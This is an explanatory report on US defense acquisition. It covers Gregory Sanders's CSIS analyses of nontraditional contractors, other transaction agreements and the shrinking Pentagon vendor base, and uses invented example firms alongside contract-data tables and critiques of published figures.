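# Gregory Sanders on nontraditional contractors, other transaction authority and commercial AI firms in US defense

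## Who Sanders is, and how a new kind of supplier can sell to the Pentagon

Gregory Sanders is a defense acquisition analyst who used public contract records to study what the US military buys, from whom, and under what kind of agreement. Sanders did this work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. For years the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in some sources from late 2025 on) has tried to buy more from companies other than its usual weapons makers, and Congress has let it use looser kinds of agreement to do so. Sanders tried to measure how far that effort had gone.

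*Defense Acquisition Trends 2023* (Sanders, Sockwell and Buda, 2024) took the measurement furthest. The paper was written for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, and its biographical note lists Sanders as a fellow in CSIS's International Security Program and deputy director of its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group, leading a team that analyzed acquisition and budget data. Sanders has a master's degree in international studies from the University of Denver and two bachelor's degrees from the University of Maryland, in computer science and in government and politics. The computer science degree is relevant because much of the work is sorting and relabeling entries in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's database of contract actions.

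The 2024 paper came out of a long series of CSIS research on contracting. Berteau, McCormick and Sanders presented *Defense Contracting Trends by Platform Portfolio* at the same symposium in 2014, and CSIS published yearly reports such as *Defense Acquisition Trends 2021* by Sanders, Jang and Holderness. CSIS's web page for the 2021 report now describes Sanders as the group's former deputy director. The group has a new name, according to CSIS's *Center for the Industrial Base* page, and the summer 2026 publications on that page are by other people, most often Jerry McGinn. The latest Sanders item on CSIS's *Government Contracting Trends* list is a brief from December 2023.

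### Cost accounting and the nontraditional contractor

Much of the policy debate is about accounting rules. The federal cost accounting standards govern how a contractor records and allocates costs on certain government contracts. An ordinary software company sells at a set price, keeps its books for shareholders and the tax office, and may not know what it cost to serve a particular customer. A contractor under "full coverage", the stricter of two levels, must follow all of the standards and file a Disclosure Statement, a written description of its accounting practices. If it later changes a practice, the government may adjust its contract prices. A firm that sells mainly to private customers would have to build this accounting system just for the government.

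The Cost Accounting Standards exempt contracts with small businesses, purchases of commercial products and services, and most fixed-price contracts that a firm wins in real competition. As a deterrent, they matter mainly for larger companies taking on expensive development work that has no market price. There is little hard evidence of how many firms they keep away. When the Cost Accounting Standards Board proposed loosening them in 2026, it received nine sets of comments, seven of them from contractors and industry associations. All were in favor, but none quantified the effect, according to the board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters* (2026).

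Congress defined "nontraditional defense contractor" by reference to these standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor* section (title 10, section 3014), a firm qualifies if it is not performing any Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the standards, and performed none for at least a year before the Pentagon asked for offers. The firm's age, size and main line of business don't affect whether it qualifies.

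Three invented firms, as they might have stood in 2023, show how little the label has to do with being new or commercial:

- Alder is a family machine shop that has made valves for the Navy since 1975 and has hardly any other customers. As a small business it has never come under the standards. It is nontraditional, though it is neither new nor commercial.
- Brightwater is a large cloud company with mostly private customers. Some years ago it also took a $120 million development contract on which the Pentagon reimburses its costs, and that work continues under full coverage. Brightwater is a commercial firm and a traditional contractor.
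- Kestrel is a joint venture that two old missile makers formed in 2022. It appeared in the contract records for the first time when it won a $200 million development contract, also under full coverage. Kestrel is a new entrant, but it is traditional and sells nothing commercially.

Firms like Alder are typical. Sanders and colleagues sometimes describe nontraditional contractors as larger companies, in contrast to small businesses, but they also note that vendors outside the standards make up the majority of defense contractors by count. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), Dan Ramish cited an estimate from George Mason University's Baroni Center that only 7.5% of the defense industrial base could not qualify. By that estimate, more than nine in ten firms could qualify, so qualifying is very weak evidence that a firm is an outsider.

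### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The wording of the definition has stayed the same, although some in Congress have tried to change it. The Senate's version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 would also have counted as nontraditional any firm that charged less than $1.1 million a year in research and bidding costs to cost-reimbursement contracts, regardless of its total Pentagon revenue. House and Senate negotiators removed the proposal, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded 'non-traditional' contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025). A U.S. Code copy from August 2026 still has the old test. Begich's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the House in June, would add Indian tribes and Native Hawaiian Organizations to the category. The House and Senate were still reconciling their fiscal 2027 bills in early October, when the U.S.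 Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The thresholds behind the definition did rise. Congress raised the basic one in the fiscal 2026 act, and the Cost Accounting Standards Board put the changes into a final rule on September 1, 2026, effective 30 days later. The standards used to apply to negotiated contracts as small as $2.5 million once a firm had won one contract above $7.5 million, but they now start at $35 million. The threshold for full coverage, which a firm can reach through one large award or several smaller ones, rose from $50 million to $100 million.

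The board estimates from FPDS data for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 that this cuts the number of entities under full coverage from 773 to 564, while $1.21 trillion of the $1.22 trillion in contract value stays covered. About 200 entities, some of which may not supply the Pentagon, could therefore leave full coverage and become nontraditional a year later without changing what they make or sell. Anyone who extends Sanders's figures past 2026 will have to separate this reclassification from real change in who supplies the military.

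Nontraditional status has also become more valuable. Section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 act gives nontraditional contractors what the National Law Review calls "sweeping relief" from government cost accounting, pricing and business-system requirements. An official who wants to reimpose a requirement has to explain why that serves the government's interest and notify Congress within 60 days. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) predicts that few contracting offices will do this for a routine award.

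This may make the status self-perpetuating. Kestrel had no earlier contracts, so it would have counted as nontraditional if it had bid for its first one in 2026. If the relief extends to the accounting standards themselves, its $200 million contract would not have brought it under full coverage, and it would have stayed nontraditional afterwards. This inference rests on summaries of the act, and the board's September list of exempt contracts counts against it because the list has no entry for nontraditional contractors.

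### An other transaction agreement, step by step

Nontraditional status also matters for agreements made under "other transaction authority" (OTA), the legal power to make agreements that are not standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchasing, does not apply to them. Kwastel and Murphy (2026) trace the Pentagon's use of the authority to 1989, when Congress gave it to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper from the research organization MITRE. Section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code now covers basic, applied and advanced research, and section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes. Congress last amended section 4022 in December 2024, according to a copy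 of the code checked in March 2026.

The authority to sign a prototype agreement belongs to the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology), the secretaries of the military departments, and anyone the Secretary of Defense designates. For agreements above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that using this authority is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the agency's senior procurement executive must find in writing that it is essential to meeting critical national security objectives, and Congress gets 30 days' notice. At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director makes both findings.

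The project has to be a prototype, but section 4022 defines the term broadly enough that no hardware is necessary. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a business process, a trial of commercial technology for a defense purpose, or "agile development activity", which means building software in short cycles.

Next, the project must meet one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent".
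- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
- The senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement, because an ordinary contract could not accommodate it or could not expand the supply base in the same way.

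A project has to meet only one of these conditions. Brightwater, a traditional contractor, could lead a project and bring in Alder for a significant part of it, or work alone and raise a third of the money. The first condition is easy to meet because Section 4022 does not define "significant" or set a minimum share of the money for the nontraditional participant. A project can therefore satisfy it while most of the funding goes to a traditional firm.

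Officials must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable" when choosing participants. The two sides then negotiate the payment schedule, rights in the software and technical data, and how to handle disputes, which regulation would largely settle in an ordinary contract. Procurement ethics rules still apply, and agreements worth more than $5 million must normally give Congress's auditors access to the books. Firms that have given no government body audit access in the past year are exempt from the audit requirement.

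Sanders and colleagues note that using this freedom to tailor each agreement is often harder on the acquisition workforce and requires extra training. The Baroni Center for Government Contracting's *Department of War OTAs through the Eyes of the Contractor* (2026) collects contractors' complaints about requests for prototypes without funding, cash-flow trouble, and officials who put the ordinary procurement rules back into agreements that were supposed to avoid them.

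Many firms take part through a consortium, a group of companies and universities whose managing organization signs the agreement with the government. When the Pentagon has a need, members propose projects, and the manager passes the work and money to those the government selects. A small firm can join without negotiating its own agreement from scratch. But the Baroni Center reports industry feedback that the Pentagon should reassess its reliance on consortia because of duplication and administrative burden. It adds that many nontraditional firms do not routinely use them.

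A supplier gains most from the production contract that can follow a prototype. The Pentagon may award that contract without a new competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. This holds even if the original request for proposals never mentioned production, and in a consortium, completing one subproject is enough. The four conditions do not have to be met again. If the production award will exceed $100 million, a senior official must find that it is essential to critical national security objectives and tell Congress.

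A Pentagon directive of March 2025 made other transactions a default for capabilities under its software acquisition pathway, yet the two sections of the law still require research or a prototype. Kwastel and Murphy want Congress to add a section for finished commercial products. They also see a legal risk in the Pentagon's older regulations, which limit prototype agreements to weapons systems. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business system, the court said in a footnote that a challenge on that ground might have succeeded if the plaintiff had raised it.

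A commercial solutions opening is a competition in which the Pentagon describes a need and invites companies to propose commercial technology that might meet it. Officials can then award a contract or an other transaction agreement. The fiscal 2026 act also allows follow-on production contracts after such awards, according to GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

### What the contract records contain

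An FPDS entry identifies the buying office, the seller and often the seller's parent company, and includes a code for the product or service. It also gives the obligation, the amount the government has legally committed. An agreement's ceiling, the most the government could pay, is a separate and often much larger number.

FPDS has no field for nontraditional status, so Sanders and colleagues inferred it. They treated a vendor as traditional in any fiscal year (October to September, named for the year in which it ends) in which it held at least one contract under the cost accounting standards. This method differs from the legal test in two ways, which produce opposite errors. First, the legal test requires full coverage, so a firm under only the lighter, "modified" coverage is legally nontraditional but traditional in Sanders's figures. Second, the law also counts subcontracts, and the Cost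 Accounting Standards Board describes government-wide data on those as limited. A company whose only full-coverage work is a subcontract for a shipbuilder would be legally traditional but look nontraditional in FPDS.

Other transaction agreements appear reliably in the data only from fiscal year 2015. When a consortium is involved, the government signs the agreement with the consortium's manager, so a count by recipient can miss the member that did the work. Production is also hard to trace because Section 4022 lets officials award it as an ordinary contract, and a successful prototype can then appear among ordinary purchases with no record of its origin. Commercial solutions openings have been labeled only since October 2022. Sanders and colleagues found 34 labeled awards, two of them with ceilings above $7.5 million, and warned that the list almost certainly missed larger ones from earlier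 years.

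## How many firms sell to the Pentagon, and how many are new

Sanders and colleagues counted about 65,900 firms with Pentagon contracts in fiscal year 2007 and 40,100 in fiscal 2023, a fall of 39%.

Sanders and colleagues left out any firm without a contract above $10,000 in 2018 dollars, because the contract size at which offices must report to FPDS has changed repeatedly and a raw count could drop just because the threshold rose. They also grouped subsidiaries under a parent company wherever FPDS named one for that year. These choices probably explain why the paper's total for fiscal 2015 is 51,900 firms, compared with 61,700 in an earlier CSIS study that Sanders co-wrote, according to Federal News Network's *DoD's vendor base shrunk by 20 percent as defense cuts set in*. If more FPDS entries named a parent in later years, part of the decline is due to better record-keeping.

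Sanders and colleagues then sorted the firms by the size of their largest federal contract, and by whether they counted as small businesses in every sector where they won work that year. Small-business status made almost no difference to the overall trend, since both groups shrank by 39%. Contract size made a large difference. Adding the two groups together gives these totals, with small discrepancies from rounding:

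| Largest contract (2018 dollars) | FY2007 | FY2015 | FY2020 | FY2023 | Change, FY2007–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $250,000 | 38,800 | 24,200 | 17,600 | 14,700 | −62% |
| $250,000 to $2 million | 13,200 | 10,300 | 9,600 | 9,000 | −32% |
| $2 million to $7.5 million | 6,200 | 5,900 | 5,500 | 5,200 | −16% |
| $7.5 million or more | 7,700 | 11,600 | 11,400 | 11,300 | +47% |
| All firms | 65,900 | 51,900 | 44,100 | 40,100 | −39% |

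Firms whose largest contract was under $250,000 account for some 24,000 of the net loss of about 26,000 firms. The number of these firms fell by 62% among small businesses and 63% among the rest. The number of firms with a contract of $7.5 million or more rose by half between 2007 and 2015 and has barely changed since fiscal 2020.

These figures are snapshots, so a firm whose largest contract grew from $200,000 to $300,000 would drop out of the lowest band without leaving the market. Sanders and colleagues write that vendors with larger contracts were less likely to exit, but showing this would require a study that followed the same firms from year to year.

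### Why the total can mislead

Sanders and colleagues argue for using several measures of the supplier base at once, because changes among marginal suppliers can obscure more consequential changes among major ones. In fiscal 2023, nearly six in ten firms had no contract above $2 million. Since fiscal 2012, such firms have received less than 2.5% of the Pentagon's contract spending each year, and all firms without a contract above $7.5 million have received no more than 5%.

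The share of money going to small businesses has stayed at 18% or more since fiscal 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly found that the number of small businesses with Pentagon awards fell by 43% between fiscal 2011 and 2020, while obligations to them rose by about 15%, according to Federal News Network's *Industrial base challenges pose risks for national security*.

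Sanders and colleagues suggest that one cause is "category management", a federal policy of pooling common purchases into large contracts with a few approved vendors. If ten bases stop buying office chairs locally and order them from one wholesaler, ten shops can disappear from the records while the wholesaler grows.

This argument is convincing about money, but a supplier's revenue is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. Alder, the invented machine shop, might hold a $150,000 contract for a valve that nobody else makes. Bresler, Bresler and Lipa (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, found that 2,343 vendors of hardware such as nuts and bolts had stopped selling to the Pentagon over about a decade. They had received $192 million in total over that period, or roughly $82,000 each. Nobody knows how many of them made specialty parts.

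It is less clear how much of the decline reflects barriers to doing business with the Pentagon. David Norquist, president of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, told a House committee that recent losses seemed to come from firms refusing to enter or choosing to leave, rather than from mergers, Federal News Network reported. Hyatt and Everhart wrote to about 45,000 contractors whose last prime contract (one held directly with the government) fell in fiscal 2015 to 2021. They received 1,037 replies, including 679 from firms that acknowledged leaving and gave a detailed reason.

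About a third of the firms confirmed as exits blamed some feature of working with the Pentagon. The next most common answers were that the firm was still bidding but had no current contracts, or was working only as a subcontractor, according to McGinn, Kojac and colleagues (2025), in *Government Contracting Trends and Performance Index*. The conference version of the survey, *The 'Shrinking' defense industrial base*, concludes that existing estimates of exits are probably inflated by about 50%. Only about 2% of the firms replied, so these proportions are rough. The survey also couldn't reach companies that looked at the paperwork and never bid. If there are many of them, the effect should appear in the number of first-time vendors.

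### How long new entrants last

Sanders was one of five authors of an earlier study of first-time vendors. Hunter, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *New Entrants and Small Business Graduation in the Market for Federal Contracts*, took the vendors that first appeared in FPDS in each year from 2001 to 2006. They followed each year's group for ten years and checked again in 2016. They identified vendors by DUNS number, an identifier that covered one line of business at one location. A "new entrant" could therefore be a start-up, an old company making its first government sale, or a new worksite of an existing contractor. For vendors new to the Pentagon, they found:

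| Year of entry | New vendors | Active after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10,471 | 69% | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| 2002 | 16,633 | 69% | 57% | 37% | 21% |
| 2003 | 20,969 | 66% | 54% | 32% | 19% |
| 2004 | 22,381 | 61% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| 2005 | 22,481 | 57% | 39% | 23% | 17% |
| 2006 | 15,624 | 56% | 37% | 21% | 18% |

A smaller share of the later groups lasted, which may partly reflect the method. Hunter and colleagues looked for earlier contracts only within their study period, so the 2001 group may include established suppliers returning after a gap, which would tend to last longer than real newcomers. The later groups also spent more of their first ten years under the federal budget caps that followed a 2011 law. A merger could count as an exit if the buyer closed the worksite and its number went out of use.

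Turnover is also high among American businesses in general. Hunter and colleagues cite research showing that 36% to 51% of those founded in 2005 survived five years, depending on the sector. The comparison is loose, because a company that stops selling to the Pentagon may be doing well elsewhere. Size made no consistent difference to how long new entrants lasted. Small entrants outlasted larger ones in the 2004 and 2005 groups, while larger ones did better in the 2002 and 2003 groups.

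Hunter and colleagues also measured "graduation", meaning that a firm entered as a small business, outgrew that status, and was still selling ten years later. The rate fell from 13.5% of small entrants in the 2001 group to 6.3% in the 2006 group, mostly because fewer firms lasted ten years. The few that graduated generally won more money than all the small entrants that didn't. The smallest suppliers are worth watching despite their tiny share of spending, because they probably include some of the next decade's larger contractors and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

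### About 5,000 new firms a year

The number of first-time Pentagon vendors began to fall in 2006, while military spending was still growing and two years before the financial crisis. McGinn and colleagues count 17,244 in fiscal 2009, 4,123 in fiscal 2022 and 4,683 in fiscal 2023. They treat a vendor as new if it has no earlier contract on record since fiscal 2001. This somewhat inflates the early figures, because a supplier returning after a ten-year gap would count as new in 2009 but not in 2023. New entrants have stayed close to 11% of all Pentagon contractors since about 2013, so their number has fallen roughly in step with the total number of contractors.

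*Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* (CSIS, June 2026) reports roughly 5,000 new firms in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, a turnaround after several years of decline. CSIS takes this, along with the growth in money going to nontraditional contractors, as a sign of rising commercial participation and innovation. In a May 2026 slide presentation, *Accelerating Warfighting Capabilities*, McGinn put the earlier decline at over 40% in a decade and saw it as a sign of persistent barriers to entry.

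The number of new vendors has partly recovered. According to yearly figures from Bresler and colleagues, it fell from 7,886 in fiscal 2015 to 4,094 in fiscal 2022, then rose to 5,080 in fiscal 2024, which is 24% above the low point but still 36% below 2015. The count includes new firms regardless of what they sell. A motel that housed a few soldiers for a night would count, and so would Kestrel, the invented joint venture of two old missile makers, in its first year.

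### What kind of firms they are

Bresler and colleagues, who work for a company that sells data analysis to federal and commercial clients, tried to count the Pentagon's vendors. They used contracts in the Federal Procurement Data System that the Pentagon both funded and awarded from fiscal 2015 to 2024, and treated each registration number as one vendor. They classed a vendor as new in the year of its first such contract in records going back to 1977, and as departed if it received Pentagon money in one year of the period but none in any later year through 2024.

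By these definitions, 59,189 vendors entered and 94,849 left, and the total number of vendors fell from 67,797 to 48,035. Bresler and colleagues say that about two vendors left for every one that entered, and conclude that the market "remains largely inaccessible" to outsiders.

The ratio makes the decline look steeper than it was because it leaves out vendors that stop for a year or more and then come back. Of the 48,554 vendors active in fiscal 2023, 11,236 had no contract in 2024. Those that stayed plus 5,080 new vendors make about 42,400, but the 2024 total was 48,035. The other 5,600 or so must have been former vendors returning after a gap, and they outnumbered the new ones. Some of the 11,236 will presumably return too. Bresler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overstate departures, especially in the last years of the data.

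Not all the new vendors are new companies. About 14% had a sign of affiliation with an existing contractor, such as "joint venture" in the name, a different parent company on record, or a shared website.

To judge whether entrants were innovative, Bresler and colleagues scored each one on its first-year contracts:

- three points for an award under the Pentagon's small-business research programs (known as SBIR and STTR)
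- two for a prototype under an other transaction agreement, and one for production under such an agreement
- two for a research and development product code
- one each for a commercial product or service, an information technology or software code, and small-business status

Vendors with two points or fewer, 83% of the total, counted as "traditional", a label unrelated here to the legal category of traditional contractor. Bresler and colleagues call the results "a damning indictment" of a decade of policy and say that most first-time vendors don't sell commercial technology.

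The score can't show that most entrants sell ordinary goods and services, because it gives points mainly for taking part in government research programs. If a large cloud company like Brightwater made its first Pentagon sale today, a commercial software subscription, it would get one point for being commercial and one for software, and count as traditional. A small laboratory with no private customers could get six points from a single small-business research award. The claim may well be true, but a better test would have been to look at what entrants sell to customers other than the Pentagon.

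The evidence on how new vendors enter is stronger. The small-business research programs accounted for at most 10.4% of new vendors' first contracts in any year, and other transaction agreements for at most 1.8%, according to the slides by Bresler and colleagues. These figures probably omit firms that entered as members of a consortium. Even so, the large majority of new vendors entered through ordinary contracts.

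Nearly a third of the new vendors had their first and last contract action within 12 months, and 43% were gone within about a year. In the 2018 study, the worst-performing group took three years to lose 44% of its firms. Retention may have worsened, but Bresler and colleagues don't mention a minimum contract size, and about 15% of their single-year vendors were hotels where the Pentagon had bought rooms once.

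### Five thousand arrivals and a net gain of 248

The number of defense contractors seems to have stopped falling. Bloomberg Government, a data and news service, counted 71,655 prime vendors in fiscal 2011 and 46,180 in fiscal 2020, according to Tritten and Murphy's *Fewer Defense Companies in Military Spending Boom Raise Alarms*. *State of Play in Defense Acquisition* (2026), a May briefing, puts the number at 43,373 in fiscal 2025, up 248 from the year before and 505 from fiscal 2022. Across the whole federal government, the number of contractors fell 3% in fiscal 2025, mostly among smaller vendors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026).

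If the Bloomberg total and the CSIS figure of 5,000 entrants described the same set of firms, a rise of only 248 in the total would mean that about 4,750 firms left, or 11% of the previous year's contractors. That assumes no former vendors returned. If another 5,600 did, as in fiscal 2024 according to the Bresler figures, the same two numbers would imply about 10,350 departures, or nearly a quarter of the previous year's contractors.

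The two counts may well cover different sets of firms. For fiscal 2020, Bloomberg's total of 46,180 lies between Sanders's 44,100, which groups subsidiaries and has a $10,000 floor, and the 53,965 registration numbers in the Bresler data, so Bloomberg may be combining some registrations that other studies count separately. If 14% of the 5,000 entrants were offshoots of existing contractors, and Bloomberg already counted them under their parents, only 4,300 would be new to its list and the lower estimate of departures would drop to about 4,050. Bloomberg's count also covers only unclassified prime contracts, as its analyst Paul Murphy explained in Federal News Network's *A closer look at the shrinking defense industrial base*, so a firm that moved to classified work or became a subcontractor would drop out of the count while still supplying the military.

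## How much money goes to nontraditional firms and through other transaction agreements

Sanders and colleagues estimated that nontraditional contractors won $94.7 billion of Pentagon contract money in fiscal 2023, about 21% of the $456.2 billion total. In 2023 dollars, that was 9.3% more than in fiscal 2020 but 9% below a peak of $104.1 billion in fiscal 2012. The figure was higher in fiscal 2021 and 2022, when pandemic purchases pushed it up. Other transaction agreements, which the paper counts separately from contracts, came to another $15.7 billion.

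### How Sanders inferred who is nontraditional

Sanders and colleagues had to infer each firm's status from its contracts, and they reached the total in four steps:

1. They started with an FPDS field called "Cost Accounting Standards Clause", which shows whether a contract is under the standards, exempt from them, or covered by a waiver.
2. In fiscal 2011 the field stopped covering task orders, which are individual purchases under a larger contract. Where a label was missing, they compared the entry with the federal exemption rules. If no exemption seemed to apply, they assumed that the standards did.
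3. They classed a firm as traditional for the year if any of its contracts came under the standards.
4. They added up the contract money that went to nontraditional firms in each year.

The exemptions cover commercial purchases, competitive fixed-price contracts, sealed bids, contracts under $2 million and some rarer cases, such as contracts with foreign governments. The method also treats a vendor as exempt if it is a small business in all its lines of work or has no contract above $7.5 million.

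Because one contract determines a firm's status for the whole year, large sums can change category from one year to the next. Suppose Brightwater, the invented cloud company, sells the Pentagon $300 million of ordinary cloud service a year alongside its development contract. That money doesn't count as nontraditional while the development contract runs, but all of it counts in the first fiscal year after the contract ends, even though the service is the same. A successful newcomer's sales stop counting as nontraditional when it wins development work under the standards, so the total can miss some of the successes it is supposed to track.

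### How far to trust the $94.7 billion

The missing labels mostly affect comparisons with the more distant past. Nontraditional firms also received more in fiscal 2007 to 2010 than in 2023, but FPDS still labeled task orders in those years, so the comparison mixes recorded labels with inferred ones. To fill the gaps, Sanders and colleagues applied the rules that took effect in August 2018 to every year. A $1 million task order from fiscal 2012 therefore counts as exempt under the $2 million threshold, whether or not the rules exempted it at the time. If the older rules were stricter, the fiscal 2012 peak is too high. Comparing fiscal 2020 with 2023 is safer because the same rules apply to both years, although 2020 already included some pandemic spending.

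FPDS also marks many contracts as exempt for no reason that Sanders and colleagues could identify, which they call "troubling". But these contracts overwhelmingly belong to firms that count as traditional anyway, so explaining them would probably not change the total much.

Small firms qualify as nontraditional by size alone, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about commercial technology. Small businesses won 19.6% of Pentagon contract money in fiscal 2022. If their share was similar in 2023, they received about $89 billion, close to the $94.7 billion nontraditional total. The two groups don't match exactly, since some small businesses hold a contract that FPDS labels as covered, and some nontraditional contractors are very large. But small businesses could well account for most of the total, and many of them may be long-standing suppliers like Alder, the invented machine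 shop. The paper's chart of exemptions doesn't show small businesses' full share. It assigns each contract to the first exemption that applies, so a small firm's commercial sale appears as commercial.

The estimate is more reliable as a measure of change over a few years. Sanders and colleagues read it as a sign that the industrial base is starting to recover to its level before the budget caps of the 2010s, and the shares support that interpretation. Total spending on contracts and other transactions was 7% lower in fiscal 2023 than in 2020, so the nontraditional share rose from about 17% to 20%.

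The reason for the rise is less clear. Commercial purchases from traditional and nontraditional firms came to $84.0 billion in fiscal 2023, up 1.5% from 2020. Contracts exempt because of competition fell 15.9% to $40.65 billion. Together these two markets shrank by about 5%. Either nontraditional firms won a larger share of them, or money moved to contracts that are exempt for other reasons, or some firms changed category, as Brightwater would.

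### The 2026 CSIS figures

In its June 2026 report on the industrial base, CSIS puts obligations to nontraditional firms at $60.9 billion in fiscal 2015 and $122.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Comparing the 2025 figure with the $94.7 billion for 2023 would imply a 29% increase.

The two series shouldn't be joined like that. Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts, who wrote the 2026 report, don't explain in its text how they classified firms or whether they adjusted the dollars for inflation. If the figures are in current dollars and prices rose by 30% over the ten years, the apparent doubling becomes real growth of about 55%. The higher accounting thresholds described earlier took effect only in October 2026, so they can't have caused the increase. Readers can reasonably conclude from CSIS that the money grew substantially, but not that it grew by a particular amount after Sanders's last estimate.

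### Other transactions after the pandemic

In fiscal 2023, obligations for prototypes under other transaction agreements rose 30.4% to $13.6 billion, according to Sanders and colleagues. Obligations for production nearly doubled, from $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The Army was still the largest user, but the Navy, the Air Force, DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency each had at least $400 million in agreements. The Navy and Air Force had also begun to use the agreements more for production, though only for $204 million and $102 million respectively.

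Prototype spending was still well below its fiscal 2020 peak, which came from Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The Pentagon handled much of the program's contracting. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Pentagon awarded around $9 billion for vaccine development and manufacturing in fiscal 2020. An earlier GAO study found that the medical consortium received $8.0 billion from fiscal 2019 to 2021, more than any other consortium.

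GAO also gives inflation-adjusted figures for the years after the peak. Adding up its categories produces these totals:

| Fiscal year | Prototypes | Production | Total | Share through consortia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.8 billion | 48% |
| 2022 | $10.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.8 billion | 51% |
| 2023 | $14.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $16.2 billion | 45% |
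| 2024 | $16.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $18.2 billion | 41% |

The fiscal 2023 total is about 3% higher than the one from Sanders and colleagues, probably because the two studies use different base years for prices.

The fiscal 2021 total includes $3.4 billion that the Army spent on the pandemic response. Without it, the drop in 2022 is about 12% instead of 30%, and the 2024 total is about 35% above 2021. This supports Sanders and colleagues' view that the use of other transaction agreements had become "sustained and diversified" and did not depend on vaccines.

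They also thought it implied growing confidence among the officials who write the agreements, but the evidence for that is weaker. Officials at one Pentagon component told GAO they had turned down requests for production agreements because they lacked experienced staff. Army officials said their leadership had told them to use ordinary contracts for some production work because it was too expensive for other transactions. GAO also examined 18 weapon programs that had used prototype agreements, and ten of them had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts before production. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that many officials liked the flexibility for prototypes and wanted the usual protections once the sums got larger.

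For the same reason, the production column is a poor measure of how many prototypes succeed. The Pentagon has asked its offices to list the ordinary production contracts that follow prototypes. It reported 48 for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven of them were ordinary production contracts. Better figures exist for the Defense Innovation Unit, which awarded 450 prototype agreements from fiscal 2016 through 2023 and moved 62 projects, about 14%, into production.

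### A quarter of research money, not three tenths

Sanders and colleagues write that "over 3 in 10 dollars" spent on research or prototypes in fiscal 2023 went through other transactions. Their own figures give a lower share. Research and prototype spending came to $56.8 billion, including the $13.6 billion in prototype agreements:

$$\frac{13.6}{56.8} \approx 24\%$$

Adding the $2.1 billion for production to the numerator would raise this only to 28%. The paper's figure may come from dividing the prototype agreements by the research contracts alone:

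$$\frac{13.6}{56.8 - 13.6} = \frac{13.6}{43.2} \approx 31\%$$

That would be the ratio of one kind of spending to the other, not a share of the total. The correct share is still large for a method used for only $1.8 billion of spending in fiscal 2016.

### Fiscal 2025 and 2026

Policy since early 2025 should have increased the totals. According to Kwastel and Murphy, the March 2025 directive on software was followed by an executive order in April that set a general preference for other transactions, and the Pentagon's November acquisition strategy directed officials to use them for prototypes and follow-on production where appropriate.

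The software directive had "mixed results" in the second and third quarters of fiscal 2025, according to GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) describes spending as steady. GovWin is a market-research service for contractors, and its series covers only information technology, so total spending through other transaction agreements could have moved differently. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, and the Pentagon publishes its contract data after a 90-day delay, so a complete total for that year can't appear before the end of December 2026.

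### What "over 90%" means

According to Sanders and colleagues, over 90% of other transaction money since fiscal 2020 has gone to vendors "with significant participation by nontraditional entities". GAO found about 94%, or $59 billion, for fiscal 2021 to 2024. This is not necessarily the share that nontraditional firms receive, because the FPDS field behind GAO's figure records only whether at least one such firm takes part to a significant extent, not whether it leads the project or how much it is paid.

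Suppose a missile maker receives a $100 million agreement and pays Alder $8 million for an essential valve. Under Pentagon guidance, a firm's participation can be "significant" if it supplies a key new technology, so the whole $100 million could count toward the 94%. The figure was also bound to be high because significant participation is one of the legal conditions that can qualify a project for a prototype agreement.

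The Pentagon does not know how much of the $59 billion reached nontraditional firms. GAO's list of the ten largest recipients gives a partial answer:

- Four consortium managers received $24.5 billion, most of which they passed on to members.
- Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, all traditional contractors, received $8.2 billion directly, or 13% of all other transaction money.
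- Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca, both nontraditional, received $3.2 billion.

The four traditional firms will have passed some of their money to nontraditional subcontractors. On most of the 18 weapon programs, a traditional company was the prime contractor and nontraditional firms supplied parts or materials such as special optics for lasers or high-strength alloys for artillery. In four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional firms made up 80% to 85% of members but led only about 50% to 60% of projects. This suggests that nontraditional firms' share of the money is well below 94%, though it could still be more than half.

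An agreement's ceiling can far exceed the amount obligated. Microsoft's largest agreement was a production agreement with the Army worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset. After technical problems and delays, the Army cut the program back, and by April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion.

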